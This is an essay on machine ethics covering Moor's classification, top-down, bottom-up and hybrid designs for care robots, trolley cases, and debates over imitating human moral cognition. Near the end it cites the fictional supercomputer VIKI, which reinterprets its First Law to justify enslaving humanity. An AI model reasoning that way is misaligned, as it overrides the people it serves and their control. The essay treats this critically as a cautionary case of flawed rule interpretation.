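# Human moral reasoning as a model for artificial intelligence

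## Human moral judgement and machines that make moral decisions

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account in their decisions. It took shape in the 2000s, drawing on computer science and moral philosophy. It is distinct from the older field of computer ethics, which studies what people do with computers.

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gives an engineering reason for studying machine ethics. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, different companies supply its parts, and often nobody can foresee how the whole will respond to something new. When such a machine runs a railway or looks after patients, its designers cannot make every morally significant choice in advance, so the machine has to make some of them. These choices may look trivial. Colin Allen, a philosopher and one of the paper's three authors,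 once drove from Texas to California and found near the Pacific coast that his credit card no longer worked, because the card company's computer had classed a fuel purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. The paper concedes that a tank of fuel carries little moral weight, but the stakes are higher when an automated medical system refuses somebody a life-saving operation.

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to make moral decisions without a person's direct input. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious, or that anyone could hold it responsible for its actions. *Artificial morality* (2005) set out the aim of designing artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. Its three authors disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but thought the engineering could go ahead regardless.

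Some researchers avoid the term "artificial moral agent". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, refers only to "ethical machines" because philosophers dispute what an agent is. It cites a definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, under which a moral agent must choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules. Himma also thinks moral agency requires consciousness. There may never be an artificial moral agent by that standard, but the weaker sense of the term is enough for asking how a machine should behave and how to build it.

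### Moor's four levels

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sets out the best-known classification of machines that make moral decisions, distinguishing them by how much of the ethics happens inside the machine.

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount and checks that the money is there. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to use a fictional example here, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent*,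 typically a normal adult human, does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something).

Moor thought researchers should aim to build explicit agents, because full ethical agency might never be possible in a machine, and a robot on a battlefield or in a disaster area would need more than fixed safety features. He described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it, but the boundary may not be sharp. In an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent might simply act as if it had general principles.

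That concession matters more now than it did then. A language model, which developers train to predict text and usually then to act as an assistant, can name a principle, apply it to a case that nobody anticipated and defend the result. It is much harder to tell whether the model used that principle to reach its decision, and Moor's scheme includes no test for this. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the related complaint that Moor never defines "agent", which leaves it open to dispute whether an aircraft's autopilot belongs on the scale at all. The scale is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

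### One care robot, three designs

Suppose an elderly woman who lives at home with a care robot has not moved from her chair for some time. She may be asleep, thinking or ill. Misselhorn (2019) uses a case like this in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* to show how autonomy and health can conflict when the robot must decide how soon and how obtrusively to intervene.

If the designers could foresee every such situation, they could write a response to each one and the robot would need no moral reasoning. Yale Scientific gives the example of a simple care robot, whose makers can expect and plan for a patient refusing medication. A robot built this way would be what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent. The three approaches below are for robots that will meet situations their makers did not expect.

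In a *top-down approach*, designers state an ethical theory or a set of rules in advance, and the software derives from it what to do. Misselhorn's example is an elder-care design by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson with three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to promote her welfare and to keep her from harm. These are prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. For the woman in the chair, respect for autonomy is a reason to leave her alone, and the duty to prevent harm is a reason to check on her. The software therefore needs a further rule that determines when each duty takes priority. With that rule in place, an inspector can see from the rules why the robot knocked or did not knock.

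Choosing the rules is difficult because neither philosophers nor the public agree on moral principles, and abstract principles still have to be interpreted for particular cases. Misselhorn also finds the three duties too coarse, since they treat physical health and mental well-being as one thing and leave out privacy and dignity. A single general rule is no better. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and Moor points out that a robot assistant following that law might obstruct many of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk.

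In a *bottom-up approach*, the machine acquires its moral behaviour from examples, feedback or simulated development. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), describes a robot that tries different actions and learns from rewards for the praiseworthy ones. In training, the care robot would try speaking to a motionless person, waiting or telephoning a relative. Its trainers would reward the responses they approved of, without writing down a rule about autonomy. If the training worked, the robot would learn to treat a doze after lunch differently from a slump at an odd hour, though perhaps no one could explain exactly how it distinguished them.

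Misselhorn would keep bottom-up systems in the laboratory because their makers cannot say when such a system has finished learning to be moral, cannot easily predict what it will do, and cannot reconstruct its reasons afterwards. Her objections apply fully to language models, which get much of their moral behaviour from examples and feedback, yet people use these models outside the laboratory.

For care at home, Misselhorn recommends a *hybrid approach*, which combines a fixed framework of values with learning inside it. Researchers first interview people who receive care about which values matter to them, then write short scenarios in which those values conflict. The robot presents these scenarios to its user and uses her choices to build a profile of how she ranks values such as autonomy, health and privacy. It keeps correcting the profile as she comments on its decisions. The robot would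 be discreet with a user who prizes her independence and does not fear a fall, but would check early on an anxious user. *Machine Ethics in Care* examines a stronger version of the idea, in which the robot serves as its user's "moral avatar".

Misselhorn's plan was a roadmap rather than a working machine, and she recognizes a weakness in it. An old person who has come to feel useless may rank her own health very low, and a robot that learned this ranking accurately would neglect her. Misselhorn proposes discussing such preferences with people in interviews and focus groups instead of simply recording them, though someone must still decide which preferences need discussion.

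### How people judge

*Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) describes people as hybrids too, because their decisions depend on duties, consequences and their own dispositions, none of which always comes first. These processes also run at different speeds. People have time to consider only a few questions before acting, and they consider the rest afterwards, hoping to respond better next time.

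According to dual-process theory in psychology, people reach judgements partly by fast, automatic intuition and partly by slow, effortful deliberation. Someone who sees a man kick a dog can disapprove without reasoning about it, but she may deliberate for weeks over whether to move her father into a nursing home. The two processes often produce the same judgement. Cases where they produce different judgements are the interesting ones for a theory of moral cognition (the mental processes by which people reach moral judgements and act on them).

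Many of the fast responses are emotional. Guilt, compassion and indignation are moral emotions, which are feelings tied to right and wrong that also move people to act. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether they help. Wallach contrasts the Stoics, who thought emotion corrupts moral decisions, with David Hume, who thought moral sentiment motivates them. Designers will eventually have to address this disagreement, because a robot without feelings will need something else to serve whatever function feelings serve in people.

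The standard illustration is a pair of thought experiments that descend from a case the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the *switch* case, a runaway train will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path. Wallach reports that most people would divert the train but only a small percentage would push the man. The choice in both cases is between five lives and one, so people who answer this way are not simply counting lives.

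The dual-process explanation is that the thought of shoving a man to his death triggers a quick aversion that the number of lives saved seldom overcomes, while the thought of throwing a switch triggers a much weaker one. A rival explanation is that people follow a principle against using someone as a means, though they may be unable to state it. In the bridge case, the man's body is the means of stopping the train, whereas diverting the train would work just as well if the worker on the side track were absent. Both explanations fit people's answers to the two cases, but they would lead a programmer to build quite different machines.

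Neither explanation settles what the bystander ought to do. The claim that few people would push the man describes human judgement, and anyone who infers from it the moral judgement that pushing him is wrong faces the objection that no *ought* follows from an *is*. Allen and colleagues expected some philosophers to accuse them of confusing the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They replied that it was too early to leave psychology out, since nobody had yet shown how far moral competence depends on developing the right emotional reactions. That is a fair reason to study how people judge, but it does not show that people judge well. It also leaves open whether a machine should learn from people's first reactions or from their considered judgements, which they make with adequate information and after reflection.

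### Imitating answers, process and architecture

A proposal to copy human morality can mean one of three things. *Imitating answers* means making a machine give the verdicts people give, whatever happens inside it. *Imitating process* means making it reach those verdicts by the steps people use. *Imitating architecture* means giving it the general organisation, drives or learning history that, according to some theory, produces human moral cognition.

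The footbridge case shows how imitating human verdicts differs from imitating the process or the architecture that produces them. A program could match the majority's verdicts with a two-line table that lists "divert" for the switch case and "do not push" for the footbridge case. Nothing in the table would correspond to aversion, deliberation or a man on a bridge. To imitate the process, on the dual-process account, a programmer would need one component that counts lives and another that responds strongly to harm by direct physical force, and the verdict would depend on which response was stronger. To imitate the architecture, a developer might build a machine that has some concern for others and learns through years of correction by the people around it. Nobody would program in a verdict on the footbridge case, and the machine might even decide to push, as do a few people who presumably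 have much the same architecture as everyone else.

The differences show up when the case changes. If a lever opens a trapdoor under the large man, so that nobody has to touch him, the table has no entry for the case. The machine with two components will still give an answer, and if the dual-process account is right, that answer should shift in the same direction as people's answers. A much larger table, or a model that has learned from millions of human verdicts, might also get the trapdoor case right, so a correct answer alone does not show which kind of imitation produced it. A robot also has options that no record of human answers would suggest, such as jumping off the bridge itself, as Wallach imagines.

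Tests that look only at conduct cannot separate the three. One such test is the Moral Turing Test, which Allen had developed with two other colleagues. A judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. Allen and colleagues note that being indistinguishable from humans may be too low a standard. Moor preferred to ask the robot for its justifications, because people disagree so much about the verdicts. But a machine can give a good justification that played no part in its decision.

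Moor did not think a machine had to follow a human process to make moral decisions. A chess program plays well without being conscious. A robot without empathy might still use a database of human needs, and of the behaviour that reveals them, to infer what a nurse recognises by feeling. Much of the disagreement about copying human morality depends on whether such inference would work in hard cases, which is a factual question.

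A machine is *ethically reliable* if it acts acceptably across many cases, including unfamiliar ones and ones where acting well requires a sacrifice. The two-line table fails as soon as the case is unfamiliar. Sacrifice is a separate problem. For example, a care robot may have to report its own dosing error even though the report will take it out of service, and a high score on trolley problems is no evidence that it would. People also differ over what is acceptable, and competence does not always give a machine the right to decide. Moor remarks that a robot might be perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably want to choose it herself.

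Research and debate have since centred on two questions. The first is whether trying to build such machines teaches people something about their own morality that they would not have learned by studying one another. The second is whether copying humans' answers, their decision process or their cognitive architecture is a sound way to make a machine ethically reliable.

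## The claim that building moral machines teaches us about human morality

Machine ethicists often say that trying to build a moral machine will improve our understanding of morality. Some expect to learn about ethical theories, some about human psychology, and some about their own values. Learning about one of these doesn't necessarily teach us about the others. For example, a programmer might find a gap in Kant's ethics without learning anything about why people keep their promises.

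### Learning about ethical theories

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented at a workshop in 1991, the computer scientist James Gips hopes that trying to program an ethical theory will reveal the knowledge and assumptions inside it, which would be worth knowing even if nobody had ever lived by the theory. He reasons from Donald Knuth's remark that people do not really understand something until they can express it as an algorithm. Gips adds that ethical theories fill many books but seldom contain enough detail to program.

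Utilitarianism is a good example. A robot that judges actions by their consequences needs a way to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict the result of each and score it. Gips writes the score as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures how well person *i* fares and wᵢ is that person's weight. The program cannot run until somebody fills in the weights. An egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0, and a classical utilitarian weights everyone equally. Someone who worries about justice might give more weight to people who are badly off. Somebody must also decide whether p measures pleasure, happiness or something else, and who counts as a person. Gips asks whether fetuses, whales and robots do. Someone can believe for years that we should do the most good overall without noticing that she has no answer to these questions.

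But Gips drew up this list by imagining a program, without writing one, and philosophers had long argued about the items on it. Building the program would add something only if it revealed a gap that people had missed when they imagined it.

Building a robot might change which moral theory seems to suit robots best. Gips thought consequentialist theories looked the most scientific but faced a tremendous measurement problem, because nobody knows how to compare or add up people's happiness. He saw more hope in rules, such as the ten proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, which discusses an actual robot, takes the opposite view that engineers can apparently build one with consequentialist ethics, but that it is much harder to see how they would build one with an ethics of duty or virtue. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because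 a robot with few possible actions and one kind of harm to predict avoids the measurement problem that worried Gips. A theory that is easy to implement may also still be false.

Knuth's remark dates from 1973, when teaching a computer usually meant writing out the steps, and it fits learning systems badly. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that people struggle to define an algorithm for expert play at the board game Go, yet programs have reached expert level. A developer who trains a model on moral examples may likewise get good verdicts from it without being able to state the steps that produce them. Gips's argument therefore applies to top-down design but is much weaker for bottom-up design.

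Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, whose elder-care design weighs several prima facie duties, make an argument that does rely on machine learning. It appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper whose contributors defend the research separately, alone or in pairs. The Andersons list four gains they expect for the study of ethics. One is discovering principles that are implicit in ethicists' considered judgements but that nobody has stated. This assumes that experts can judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule their judgement fits, and that a program can find the rule from enough cases. Another is that the work forces people to examine inconsistencies. If ethicists judge two cases differently but can find no relevant difference, they have to revise their views.

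Together these two gains amount to a search for reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. A program can help because it can check a proposed rule against every recorded case, but its results depend on those cases. The Andersons use examples in which ethicists find the correct action clear, and they would not let machines act autonomously where there is no consensus. Their method is therefore best suited to finding rules behind judgements that ethicists already share. Even then, a rule may fit those judgements without being the one ethicists used to reach them.

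### Learning about human minds

Wallach argues that philosophers usually treat moral decisions as a matter of reason and take for granted the psychology that reasoning depends on, including emotion, conscience, experience and a grasp of what other people believe and intend. Engineers cannot take it for granted, because they have to build or train every mechanism the machine will need. They have also learned that overlooking one small consideration can make a project fail or behave destructively.

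People with different expertise would start with different parts of the problem. A moral philosopher would ask what computation a theory requires, a developmental psychologist would look for stages of learning, a mother might insist on empathy, and a roboticist would ask about sensors and memory. Engineers can build a module for each task, but Wallach thinks that combining the modules into a system that is safe and honours human values requires a more thorough understanding of moral decision-making than anyone has. He concludes that assembling a moral agent shows how fragmentary our models of human ethical behaviour are.

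In one of his examples, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, who will kill them all if they find them, and a baby begins to cry. In a philosophy seminar, the question is what anyone may do to silence the baby. Before a robot nurse in the cellar could consider that question, it would have to recognise, among other things, that the footsteps overhead belong to soldiers, that crying carries through a floor, and that rocking sometimes calms a baby. People bring this knowledge to the case without noticing.

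Wallach argues that building moral machines will show us what they lack, but this is useful to psychologists only if their theories lack it too. A robot that cannot tell a sob from a laugh may just have poor software, while psychologists may understand quite well how people tell the difference.

For support, Wallach quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who told a group of roboticists that they were doing philosophy without realising it. *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (Dennett, 1995) covers research on perception, action and intelligence, and Cog, a humanoid robot that its makers hoped would develop somewhat as an infant does, but not ethics. Dennett argues that philosophers control everything in their thought experiments, so the cases never surprise them. Roboticists also reason from simplified, artificial cases, but they have to build the robot and show that it works, even though its batteries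 run down. He concludes that their method improves on the philosophers', and he expects it to show the minimal conditions under which a mental capacity can arise.

Building a robot to handle the runaway-train case might teach us something about ethics. The bystander in that case knows for certain that five people will die unless the train is diverted, that the switch works and that nobody will jump clear. A robot at the switch would have only estimates. Its builders would soon find out how much the usual verdict, that diverting the train is permissible, depends on that certainty.

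Dennett also describes the limits of the method. Ronald de Sousa called much philosophy "intellectual tennis without a net", and Dennett says that roboticists have nets, but of variable height. They try easier feats until they find one they can get to work, and they adjust the robot when the data are disappointing. Dennett thinks this is a sensible way to explore a difficult subject. In ethics, though, it constrains a builder very little, because physical tests can show that a robot failed to carry out its decision but not that the decision was wrong. Everyone would agree that a robot that falls over has failed, but whether one that pushes a man off a bridge has failed depends on a moral standard, which the builder chooses.

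The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, wants to know whether a computer can model moral behaviour and what cognitive machinery that would take. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken literally, this makes the ability to create something necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. People have children and build large language models without fully understanding them. The saying therefore gives Winfield a reason to think our present understanding of moral behaviour is poor, but it doesn't show that a working robot would improve it.

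Winfield has a better premise, that computational models provide insights researchers cannot easily get from human subjects. An experimenter can remove one component of a model and run the same dilemma again, which nobody can do with a person. Winfield is convinced that ethical behaviour requires an agent to represent itself and others and to predict the consequences of their actions, and his robots implement a simple version of this idea. He says the experiments are far from providing an understanding of human morality.

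### Learning what we value

A driver who cannot avoid a collision may have to choose what to hit. Few people decide in advance what they would do, and Formosa and Ryan note that a human driver would act on instinct because there is no time to think. The developers of a self-driving car do have time, and their car will do something in that situation whether or not they thought about it. The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in the joint paper, concludes that such machines force people to confront old dilemmas they have preferred to ignore, rather than creating new ones. People would learn what they value when they have to decide beforehand.

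Neely's smaller example of an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine shows how this can happen. If the robot's job is to look after the person's health, and the person agreed to this, Neely thinks the robot should probably refuse. If the robot is only a tool, like a device for reaching high shelves, it should bring the wine. In palliative care, the harm to the patient's health might hardly matter. People who begin with a firm opinion about the wine may discover that it depended on an assumption about what the robot was for.

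The word "force" in Neely's argument is doubtful, because a company can settle the question privately, or leave the answer to training, without its customers ever thinking about it. In the discussion that followed Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, a commenter who claimed to have run an engineering department for more than thirty years predicted that lawyers and public-relations consultants would make all such decisions, with liability and sales in mind. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this could happen. If it does, the public will learn nothing about its values, though a few people will learn something about legal exposure.

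The Andersons' other two gains also concern values. They expect the work to direct attention to real dilemmas instead of the extreme hypothetical ones in ethics courses. For example, an elder-care robot has to balance a patient's autonomy against a doctor's instructions, and both against the need to keep its own battery charged. They also think people will see ethics afresh if they ask how machines should treat them instead of how to protect or improve their own position. They compare this to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

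The comparison with Rawls is only partly convincing. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance cannot favour themselves because they do not know their own place in society, but the maker of a care robot knows that she is not its patient. Designing the robot does not require her to imagine being the patient, though she may make better decisions if she does.

### Do people reason with ethical theories?

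In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the robot ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject the idea that building moral machines would help us better understand human morality. They quote Gips and answer that implementing ethical theories does not help us understand how people reason about morality, because the theories have little to do with that reasoning. They cite research in moral psychology on the influence of emotion, our evolutionary past and irrelevant features of a situation, while acknowledging intense debate about each line of research. They say a machine would have to combine all these factors to emulate human morality perfectly, and could not rely on ethical theory alone.

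Their premise is plausible, and some machine ethicists share it. Allen suggests that ethical theories may mainly identify the dimensions on which people evaluate actions afterwards, such as well-being or respect, rather than supply the reasons on which people act in the moment. But the premise supports only a conclusion about psychology, and Van Wynsberghe and Robbins specify that they mean human morality "in the descriptive sense". Gips mainly hoped to learn about the theories, and any gap in Kant's theory exists whether or not anyone reasons as Kant recommends. Neely's argument is also unaffected, since it concerns what people will decide when they have to.

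The objection does weaken Gips's other hope, that people who build ethical reasoning systems would learn to behave more ethically themselves. If emotion and circumstance largely determine how people act, a more precise theory may do little to improve their behavior.

In the joint paper, Adam Poulsen agrees that normative theories are not the best way to represent human morality, but says that many machine ethicists prefer learning from cases, hybrid designs or designs that start from a user's values. His reply shows that the objection does not apply to the whole field, but it does not defend the programs that do implement theories. Ben Byford replies that even if human morality is too complex to reproduce, researchers could construct part of it, or a new morality, and find the limits of computable moral reasoning in the process. A new morality might suit machines well, but studying it would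 not be a study of human morality. The limits would also be hard to establish, because one team's failure may not mean that the task is impossible.

Fabio Fossa thinks most criticism of artificial moral agents fails once we see them as tools that carry out tasks within constraints that matter morally to people. In this technical sense, moral reasoning is just the ability to select between options under such constraints. That may be all an engineer needs, but the more it differs from what people do when they deliberate, the less we can learn about human deliberation from the machine.

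Formosa and Ryan take van Wynsberghe and Robbins to mean that we can learn about morality only by studying human psychology, but the two critics did not go that far. Formosa and Ryan reply that computer models can themselves teach us about psychology, and that attempts to build moral machines will help to answer the old philosophical question of whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm. They are right about models, but their point about algorithms needs more care, since a table of verdicts is also an algorithm, and nobody would conclude from a successful table that morality is an algorithm. They also cite the Andersons' claim that one of the Andersons' programs extracted a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before.

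Formosa and Ryan accept that people could perhaps have made the same progress without building anything, but argue that it does not follow that they would have. This is a fair reason to continue the research. Still, trying to build a machine can prompt an idea without providing evidence for it, as a conversation can.

Wallach's view holds up better in this dispute than Gips's. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that a faithful emulation must combine many factors, which is close to Wallach's own starting point. Psychologists discovered those factors by studying people, not by building machines, but their experiments can leave open how the factors combine. An experiment can show that emotion affects a judgement without showing how much weight it has against a promise, or what happens when the person is also in a hurry. A builder has to specify these details in the machine, and may find that nobody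 knows them.

Building a moral machine would teach us about human morality only if the builder wanted to emulate people faithfully, but most machine ethicists want a machine that behaves well. If people help less when they are in a hurry, an accurate model of them should too, but a hospital would not want a machine that did this. A responsible designer may therefore start by removing the features that make the model informative about people.

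### When the machine works differently

Like Moor, Wallach thinks that a machine does not have to reach its moral decisions as people do. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further in an exchange with Allen, writing that we want a machine that chooses as a wise person would, whether or not it follows moral principles. A virtuous person regrets neglecting one duty for a weightier one, but Dancy sees no need for a machine to feel regret.

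Some of what such a machine lacks may be central to human morality. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen observes that for some ethical theorists the central problem of moral agency is the conflict between selfish inclination and duty, which may not arise for an artificial agent. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the joint paper, argues that people usually know the moral norms but fail to follow them because of conceit, nepotism and bias towards their own group. He hopes for machines without these weaknesses. Such machines would not face temptation, so they would be poor models of how people deal with it.

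Dennett's paper helps to explain why a working machine proves little about people. He cites Valentino Braitenberg's law that it is much easier to predict what a system will do when you have built its insides than to infer its insides from what it does. Psychologists still have to make that harder inference, because a robot that implements one mechanism does not rule out the possibility that people use another.

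The robot can still refute a claim about what is necessary. If someone argues that no agent can comfort a frightened patient without feeling compassion, a robot that comforts patients and feels nothing is a counterexample. Wallach expects to learn from the differences between people and machines as well as the similarities, and a counterexample like this could be one way to learn from a difference. But to learn how people comfort patients, researchers also need evidence from people. For instance, they might find that the robot makes the same mistakes as people, including in cases its builders did not use when designing it.

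### What would count as learning

Anyone who claims to have learned something about morality by building a machine should be able to state the lesson without mentioning the machine, and say whether it concerns a theory, human psychology or our values. "The robot hesitated between two people in danger" does not qualify, because it is a fact about a robot. The lesson should also be new, or at least settle a dispute.

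Building the machine must also have contributed to the lesson. The machine must have been able to behave in a way that would have counted against the lesson, and the builders must not have put the lesson in themselves or adjusted the machine until it appeared. Finally, the lesson needs support from outside the machine. A claim about psychology needs evidence from people, a claim about a theory must be true of the theory as its defenders state it, and a claim about our values must still seem right, on reflection, to people who did not build the machine.

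A lesson that Allen draws from thinking about morality in computational terms shows how demanding this test is. He argues that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action, so moral agents must already be disposed to react in acceptable ways. The lesson makes sense without mentioning machines, and psychologists could look for evidence of it by putting people under time pressure. It is only partly new, since Aristotle held that people become just by practising just acts, although Allen adds a reason based on limited time and information. It fails the test because building a machine played no part in it. Allen reached it by argument, at a time when, as he says himself, engineers were a long way from building an agent that combined quick dispositions with reflection on principles.

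## The case for modelling machines on human moral cognition

Designers may want to copy human moral cognition simply because it may be the best way to make a machine ethically reliable, whether or not the machine teaches us anything about people. The arguments for this view support different amounts of copying, from the whole organisation of the mind to just a shared set of concepts.

### The only working example

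In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Allen and the University of Memphis computer scientist Stan Franklin present a design for a moral agent. They describe human cognition as "the only model we currently have for general intelligence or moral decision making". They add that some animals also show higher cognitive faculties and help one another.

The paper defines moral decision-making broadly, including habits and split-second choices that express a person's values as well as the dilemmas people argue about. In one morning, somebody might notice that a colleague is upset, decide not to repeat a rumour and return excess change. People make many of these decisions with incomplete, confusing or false information, and without being able to predict the results. The paper described the few programs of the time with any sensitivity to moral considerations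 as "rudimentary". Only humans have handled this range of decisions, so engineers have good reason to study how human moral cognition works.

The paper also argues that people make many moral decisions with the same mental mechanisms they use for everything else. Philosophers and psychologists have tended to stress one mechanism each, such as reasoning, sentiment, intuition or a "moral grammar" of unconscious rules. Wallach and colleagues think that many contribute, including perception, memory and attention. If so, adding an ethics module to a machine that lacks these general mechanisms will not work, but a machine that has them already has much of what it needs to make moral decisions. Wallach and colleagues accept that some moral decisions may require extra mechanisms, which they do not try to describe.

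This argument supports imitating the architecture of human moral cognition, and it depends on the lack of alternatives. It was stronger in 2010 than it is now, because language models can discuss a far wider range of moral problems than any program of that time. But these models are not fully independent of human moral cognition, since they learned from what people wrote.

### What reasoning leaves out

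Wallach and Allen use the term "supra-rational" for the faculties a moral agent may need in addition to reasoning. Wallach, Allen and Franklin's list in *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011) includes emotions, empathy, sociability, consciousness, a bodily relationship with the environment, an understanding of what symbols mean, and a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend.

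Even a machine with a perfect grasp of utilitarianism would have to do more than apply the theory. It must also recognise that a situation raises an ethical question, separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, judge whether it knows enough, and work out what other people intend, all before it is too late to act. Wallach's robot nurse in the cellar would face the same demands.

On this view, emotions are useful partly because they direct attention. The 2010 paper quotes Douglas Watt, who describes emotion as a system that represents value throughout the brain and marks almost everything a person perceives as good or bad to some degree. Without these marks, an agent would have to work out from scratch which of countless facts were important. Wallach and colleagues think every ethical theory that programmers have considered has a similar problem, because applying it requires extensive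 knowledge of human psychology and the effects of actions.

The case for giving machines these faculties applies to machines that deal with people in social settings. *Consciousness and Ethics* says that a machine with a narrow job may need none of them, and that an agent can respond well to some moral challenges without empathy. For example, a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses does not need to read faces.

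The philosopher Steve Torrance argues that only biological organisms can be sentient, and that an agent without sentience cannot exercise the empathic rationality that moral agency requires. Wallach and colleagues take this view seriously and write that, if it is correct, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy", inferring that somebody is in pain without feeling anything themselves.

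The supra-rational argument gives good reason to think that a care robot must do some of what emotions do for people, such as picking out a frightened face in a busy room, but much less reason to think that the robot must feel fear or sympathy itself. Moor's robot with a database of human needs would be one attempt to get the benefits of emotion without the feeling, and that may be enough for many purposes.

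### Machines that people can understand and correct

In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord argue that a machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts of a person, free action and responsibility, but that philosophers have no generally accepted account of any of them. They do not expect anyone to build a machine that always does the right thing according to a general theory and can also explain its behaviour to the people working with it. They propose starting with the concepts ordinary people use and studying how those concepts depend on how the human mind is organised. As a first case, they extended a computer model of how people infer one another's mental states to cover intuitions about the self and causal responsibility.

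Suppose two nurses each give a patient the wrong dose. One misread the label, and the other wanted to hurt the patient. A robot that recorded only outcomes would treat the two events as the same. It could not understand why the family forgave one nurse and called the police about the other, and it would learn the wrong lesson if someone scolded it for its own mistake.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz make a related case in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014). They identify four components of human moral competence that a robot might need if it is to help or look after people. The first is a system of norms, with the language and concepts to talk about them. The second is moral cognition and affect, which people use to evaluate what others do. The third is the ability to make moral decisions and act on them. The fourth is the ability to communicate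 about morality, for instance by explaining one's own conduct.

Most work in machine ethics concerns decisions, and a robot could be good at those while lacking the other components. The robot might correctly decide to leave the woman in her chair but be unable to tell her daughter why. If the daughter replied that leaving her mother there was unkind, the robot could use the criticism only if it had some idea of what she meant by "unkind", including which other acts she would call unkind.

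This argument supports less copying than the argument from the only working example. The robot must use human concepts to make its decisions, but it might apply them through steps quite unlike a person's. If it decided without those concepts and only afterwards described the results in terms of kindness, people could correct its descriptions without changing its conduct.

### Rules that are too strict or too loose

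In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan describes a problem that machines would face even if everyone agreed on a moral theory: they would have to interpret its words before acting on them. For example, Kant said that we must never treat humanity merely as a means. Some philosophers take this to require people's actual consent, others their possible consent, and others principles that people would rationally agree to from an impartial standpoint.

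Programmers could impose one strict reading. They might forbid the machine to initiate physical force against a human being, but then it could not use force to get somebody off an unsafe bridge. They could add an exception for bridges, but Arvan doubts they could ever complete the list of exceptions, because people disagree about what belongs on it and values such as love and kindness are hard to turn into rules.

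Designers could instead let the machine choose among interpretations of its rules. In the film *I, Robot*, a supercomputer called VIKI has to obey Asimov's First Law, and concludes that it should enslave humanity for its own protection. Designers could permanently rule out that interpretation, but Arvan argues that this ban would again be too strict, because temporary enslavement might be justified if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Many people would still accept the ban, because a machine is much more likely to be wrong than right about such an emergency.

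Machines could also learn from human behaviour how to interpret moral words. But people steal and murder, and a machine that learned from them might do the same more effectively.

Frequent agreement with human judgement does not solve the problem. The Andersons' program GenEth agreed with five ethicists 88 per cent of the time on a test of 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan points out that the questions were easy, and that even 99 per cent agreement would be unacceptable if the other 1 per cent included something horrendous. This is a good point about any test of ethical reliability, even if one rejects his solution.

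Arvan believes that people avoid all three faults through *mental time-travel*, the ability to imagine possible pasts and futures and what it would be like to experience them. Someone tempted to steal from a shop may see that the manager is looking away and the camera seems to be off. If she has a conscience, she still worries that the manager will turn round or that she will feel guilty later. She cannot know which future she will get, so she has reason to act in a way that all her possible future selves could endorse. Some of those selves will care about other people, so Arvan argues that she has reason to treat others fairly now. He derives four principles from this: to avoid and minimise coercion, to help one another, to negotiate fair compromises when these ideals conflict with each other or with other concerns, and to develop settled dispositions to do so.

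Interpreting a moral word then becomes a kind of negotiation. The agent works out who around it acts on the four principles, and treats those people as the moral community. It estimates the range of meanings they accept for a word such as "harm", correcting for unfair differences in bargaining power. It chooses whichever meaning in or near that range best suits the situation, and responds to their criticism afterwards. Its choice slightly changes the range for whoever decides next.

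A car that worked this way would take control from its driver to avoid a bale of hay, because nearly everybody would approve. If it could save a larger number of strangers only by swerving into a car carrying the driver's friends and their children, it would probably leave the decision to the driver, because people disagree about whether friendship should count. VIKI would have detected that people were horrified and changed its plan. Arvan expects machines to follow the process more reliably than people do, because machines can simulate more outcomes. Resource-rational contractualism, a more recent theory, also explains moral judgement by the agreements people could reach.

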